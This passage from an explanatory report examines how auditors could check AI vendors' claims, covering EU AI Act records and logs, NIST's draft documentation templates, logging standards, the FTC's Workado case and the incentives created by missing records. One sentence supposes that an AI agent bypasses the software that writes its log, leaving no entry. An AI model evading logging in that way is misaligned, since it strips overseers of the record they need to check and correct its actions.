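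Keeping logs for six months may be enough for a tool that schedules interviews, but not for a dropout predictor. Wisconsin scored pupils in eighth grade, about four years before they were due to graduate. A school that deleted its logs after six months could not check those warnings against whether the pupils graduated. An auditor could argue that an "appropriate" period for such a tool lasts until graduation, but data protection law is a reason to delete pupils' records early. The school could satisfy both by keeping a coded list of warnings and dates and deleting everything else it no longer needed.

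### What the European records could settle

The records would help with some of the head teacher's three claims more than others.

| Claim | What the file and logs could settle | What they could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Performance: the predictor is accurate | Which version the provider tested, how, and with what results for each group | Whether the results hold at this school, unless it also keeps the predictions and its enrolment register |
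| Outcome: the predictor reduces dropout | Which version the school used and, if the log includes warnings, whom it flagged and when | How many pupils would have left without it |
| Ethics: the school treats pupils fairly and lawfully | Whether the provider tested for discriminatory effects, and which purpose it intended | Whether the school chose a suitable measure of fairness, or whether families understood its notices |

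The gap is widest for outcome claims, because nothing in Annex IV requires a comparison with what would have happened without the system. A provider might still need that comparison if it advertises a benefit. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and promotional and sales materials help establish that purpose. If the provider's brochure describes the predictor as a way to reduce dropout, an authority could argue that reducing dropout is the purpose and that accuracy is the wrong measure of performance. Annex IV would support this argument because it requires the provider to explain why its metrics are appropriate for the system.

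The vendor could reply that the intended use is to warn teachers and that lower dropout is only a hoped-for benefit. Nobody can know yet which reading will prevail, because the duties do not apply until December 2027. Still, the argument gives companies a reason to make their brochures match their test reports.

For ethics claims, an auditor will often learn more from the deployer than from the provider. Article 26 requires deployers to give competent people the authority to oversee the system. If a system covered by Annex III makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them that it is being used. A school could show it did this with copies of the notices and the dates it sent them.

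Evidence of human oversight is easier to fake, or at least to overestimate. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. An auditor would need the reviewer's name, the decisions they can make, what triggers an intervention, and who handles problems they can't solve. The auditor would also need a record of what people did when the system behaved abnormally.

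The 2026 amendment may make fairness claims easier to test by easing privacy restrictions. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems, in exceptional cases, to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They may use such data only where strictly necessary and under the same safeguards.

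### NIST's draft on public documentation

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a proposal from the American standards agency NIST, provides templates for describing datasets and models to the public. The guidance is voluntary, and its "requirements" apply only to a company that says its documentation conforms to them.

The document is an initial draft from July 2026. NIST took comments until 16 September and plans to submit a later version to standards bodies, where it will probably change again.

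A journalist or rejected applicant could read these documents, which is an advantage over the European file, but the documents cover less. The draft treats a model as only its architecture and parameters, so it excludes filters that check a language model's output. Amironesei and Dunietz left whole systems to future work because practices for documenting them are less mature. They also found no principled way to decide which surrounding components to include, and asked reviewers for suggestions.

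Because of this restriction, such a document best supports a company's claims about the performance of the model itself, provided that it describes the tests well enough. Claims about the finished product need more evidence. Documentation of the model alone could not show, for example, whether Claude's safeguards were active when researchers tested its answers about voting.

Outcome claims are even harder to verify from a description of the model. The outcomes the draft discusses at length are the effects of documentation, such as greater trust or slower product releases. Whether fewer pupils leave depends on what teachers and tutors do with the warnings, which a description of the model doesn't cover.

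A careful account of where a dataset came from would make some ethics claims easier to check, such as a company's promise not to train on personal data. It would not help check whether an employer told applicants about a hiring tool or whether a person approved an agent's email. Zhao proposed in comments to NIST in September 2026 that model documentation also cover the matching versions of the tool descriptions an agent uses. That would at least make it easier to check whether a company has deployed the agent it documented.

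Amironesei and Dunietz give an example of how effects vary by degree: superficial documentation might benefit trust more than no documentation. An auditor should be wary of this effect, because readers may trust a company more without having much more evidence for its claims.

### The unfinished logging standards

The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1, a European draft written for the AI Act, are meant to help companies decide what to log. Neither was final on 5 June 2026, when *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage and prEN 18229-1 the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on it. StandICT.eu's undated entry *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* also lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft.

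CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the European draft, is listed for publication on 30 May 2027, only about six months before the first logging duties apply. Companies that wait for the final text will have little time to redesign their systems. They have a strong incentive to follow the standard, because if the EU cites it in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a system built to it meets the legal requirements it covers.

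The European draft is more specific than Article 12 about the purpose of logs. Under the draft, logs should let an authority or provider reconstruct how the system was functioning, to verify that it matched the version on the market and that people used it within its intended purpose. Such logs might have exposed the change of purpose in Racine, where some schools used dropout predictions to choose pupils for a "Violence Free Zone", but they would not show whether the programme helped anyone.

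Under the draft, an expected change that does not happen can count as an event. A system could therefore log that nobody had approved an email by the time the agent sent it. That would be much better evidence than a blank field, which might mean either that nobody approved the email or that the system failed to record the approval. But if the agent bypasses the software that writes the log, there will be no entry.

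The draft also goes beyond the six-month minimum when a system could cause irreversible harm. The provider must then plan to keep logs until people can identify the harm and trace its cause. But the provider assesses these hazards itself, so two companies with similar products might keep quite different records.

The draft defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", so a vendor's logs could have a valid hash chain and still lack integrity.

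### Three responses to missing evidence

Some evidence will be missing when an auditor needs it, however detailed the standards become. For example, a vendor may say its predictor reduces dropout when nobody has studied whether it does.

Zhao and colleagues would call the claim undecidable and name the missing record. Under American advertising law, the vendor should not have made the claim without support. Under Mukundan and colleagues' Validity Case, the school could use the predictor only in ways the evidence supports.

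These positions are compatible because they concern different decisions. An auditor has to decide whether the claim is true, a vendor whether to publish it, and a school whether to act on it. If a study is missing, the auditor may be unable to reach a verdict, while the vendor may still have good reason to change its brochure. The dispute is about who should bear the consequences of missing evidence.

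### The reasonable-basis rule and Workado

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main federal law against deceptive advertising in the United States. Under its long-standing policy, a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective advertising claim before publishing it. Publishing the claim without that basis is deceptive, so the FTC does not have to prove the claim false.

If an advertisement claims a particular kind of support, for example by saying "clinical tests show", the company must have at least that support. Otherwise, the amount of evidence required depends on the product, the type of claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting the evidence, and what experts consider reasonable. A company that says its app sorts holiday photos correctly would need much less evidence than one that says its software detects sepsis.

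The FTC applied this to AI in a case against Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, which sold software for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the Federal Register (2025), the company claimed over 98 percent accuracy across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The FTC alleged that independent testing found only 53 percent accuracy on general-purpose content. Random guessing would score about 50 percent if people had written half the texts in such a test.

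Workado said it developed the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned only to classify academic writing. The company advertised the detector for all kinds of text, so even an excellent result on recognising AI-written essays would not have supported the claim.

FKKS's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* reports that the FTC proposed an order against Workado in April 2025 and approved the final version on 28 August. Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The order bars the company from advertising the accuracy of its detection products unless it has, in the FTC's words, "competent and reliable evidence". Workado must also keep the evidence behind its claims, according to State AG Report's *FTC Calls Out Workado’s Misleading AI Detection Claims*. The terms still allow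 it to advertise a narrower result that it can support.

It is less clear how much evidence would satisfy the FTC. According to Crowell's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), the standards for AI performance claims are still unsettled but will probably require information about both testing and training. A vendor that keeps the exact test set, the scores and the model version is therefore in a better position than one that has only a percentage.

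The same rule would cover an advertisement promising that a predictor cuts dropout by 10 percent, and a test of the predictor's accuracy would not be enough to support that claim. The vendor could call a vaguer promise, such as "helps every pupil thrive", a slogan rather than an objective claim, so the rule can push companies towards vaguer language as well as better evidence. The rule applies to what a vendor tells its customers, not to how a school uses the software after buying it.

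### What each response encourages

Suppose 100 vendors each claim that their software meets the same accuracy standard, and 60 of the claims are true. Of those 60 vendors, 45 have records that prove their claims. Of the 40 vendors with false claims, only 10 have records that would expose them. The remaining 45 vendors have no useful records, and 15 of them made true claims.

If auditors treated missing records as proof of falsehood, they would wrongly reject the 15 true claims. If they left all 45 claims undecided and nothing else happened, 30 vendors with false claims could keep advertising. Auditors need more evidence to tell the true claims from the false ones.

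An auditor should be more suspicious of a missing record when such records are common. Suppose 60 of 100 vendors are truthful, and a new standard leads 57 of them to keep proof, while still only 10 of the other 40 do. Of the 33 vendors without records, only 3 would be telling the truth. Today, a missing independent log is weak evidence that an AI agent's operator is dishonest, because Dai and colleagues found no such logs in the 16 agent frameworks they examined. It would be stronger evidence if most comparable companies had one.

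A neutral verdict can also reward a company for keeping nothing. Let F be the penalty for a false claim that the records prove, p the chance that they would prove one, c the cost of keeping them, and L the penalty for not having them. A company that considers only these costs will keep records if

pF + c < L

With F at €1 million, p at 0.1 and c at €20,000, L has to exceed €120,000. If there is no penalty for missing records, the company is better off without them, and raising the fine for proven falsehoods gives it even more reason not to keep them. A smaller penalty may be enough, since a company can also use good records to win customers or clear itself of a false accusation.

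The best solution to this problem is to penalise the missing record without deciding whether the claim is true. The AI Act can work this way. A provider whose technical file is incomplete breaches Article 11 even if its software is excellent. For the systems that the EU's AI Office supervises directly, the 2026 amendment provides for fines for giving incomplete or misleading answers to a request. The Office can also impose daily payments of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily income or turnover until the company complies with a formal demand for information. None of this requires the Office to decide that a claim is false.

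The penalty should depend on why the record is missing. The email firm lost an hour of its authorization server's log while moving storage, which is careless but may not be dishonest. A school that deletes pupils' data because the law requires it has done nothing wrong, even if an auditor later needs that data. A vendor that deletes its test results after an auditor asks for them is much harder to excuse. If auditors reported all three only as "evidence unavailable", readers would not learn why each record was missing, which is the most useful part.

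Companies can also misuse the absence of evidence, as when a vendor says there is "no evidence of bias" but nobody has collected the data that would reveal it. In New York City, one auditor passed hiring tools even though it lacked demographic data for most applicants. Missing data is not evidence that the tools are fair or that they discriminate.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

A school may have to decide whether to use a predictor before anyone can settle the vendor's claims. Mukundan and colleagues suggest that when the evidence supports only a range of possible values, an institution should ask whether its proposed action would be justified at every value in that range.

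Suppose that, because of missing data, a college knows only that its software wrongly flags between 5 and 20 percent of part-time students who would have passed. If a flag leads to an offer of free tutoring, the college could reasonably use the software even if the rate is 20 percent. If a flag makes students repeat a term, the college might accept 5 percent but not 20, so it shouldn't use the software for that purpose until it has better data.

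Restricting a system's use is more practical than banning every use without full evidence, but only if the restriction holds. A college that calls its flags "advisory" has changed little if its staff always follow them.

For outcome claims, the most useful restriction may be to allow the system only in a trial. Schools can't produce evidence of the predictor's effect if a rule forbids them to try it until that evidence exists. The amended AI Act allows providers to test high-risk systems in real conditions before putting them on the market, alone or with prospective users, if they follow a testing plan and meet the Act's other conditions. A vendor could use such a test to provide warnings to a randomly chosen group of schools and record the outcomes for both that group and the rest. Until it had the results, the vendor could advertise the accuracy it had measured, but not a reduction in dropout.
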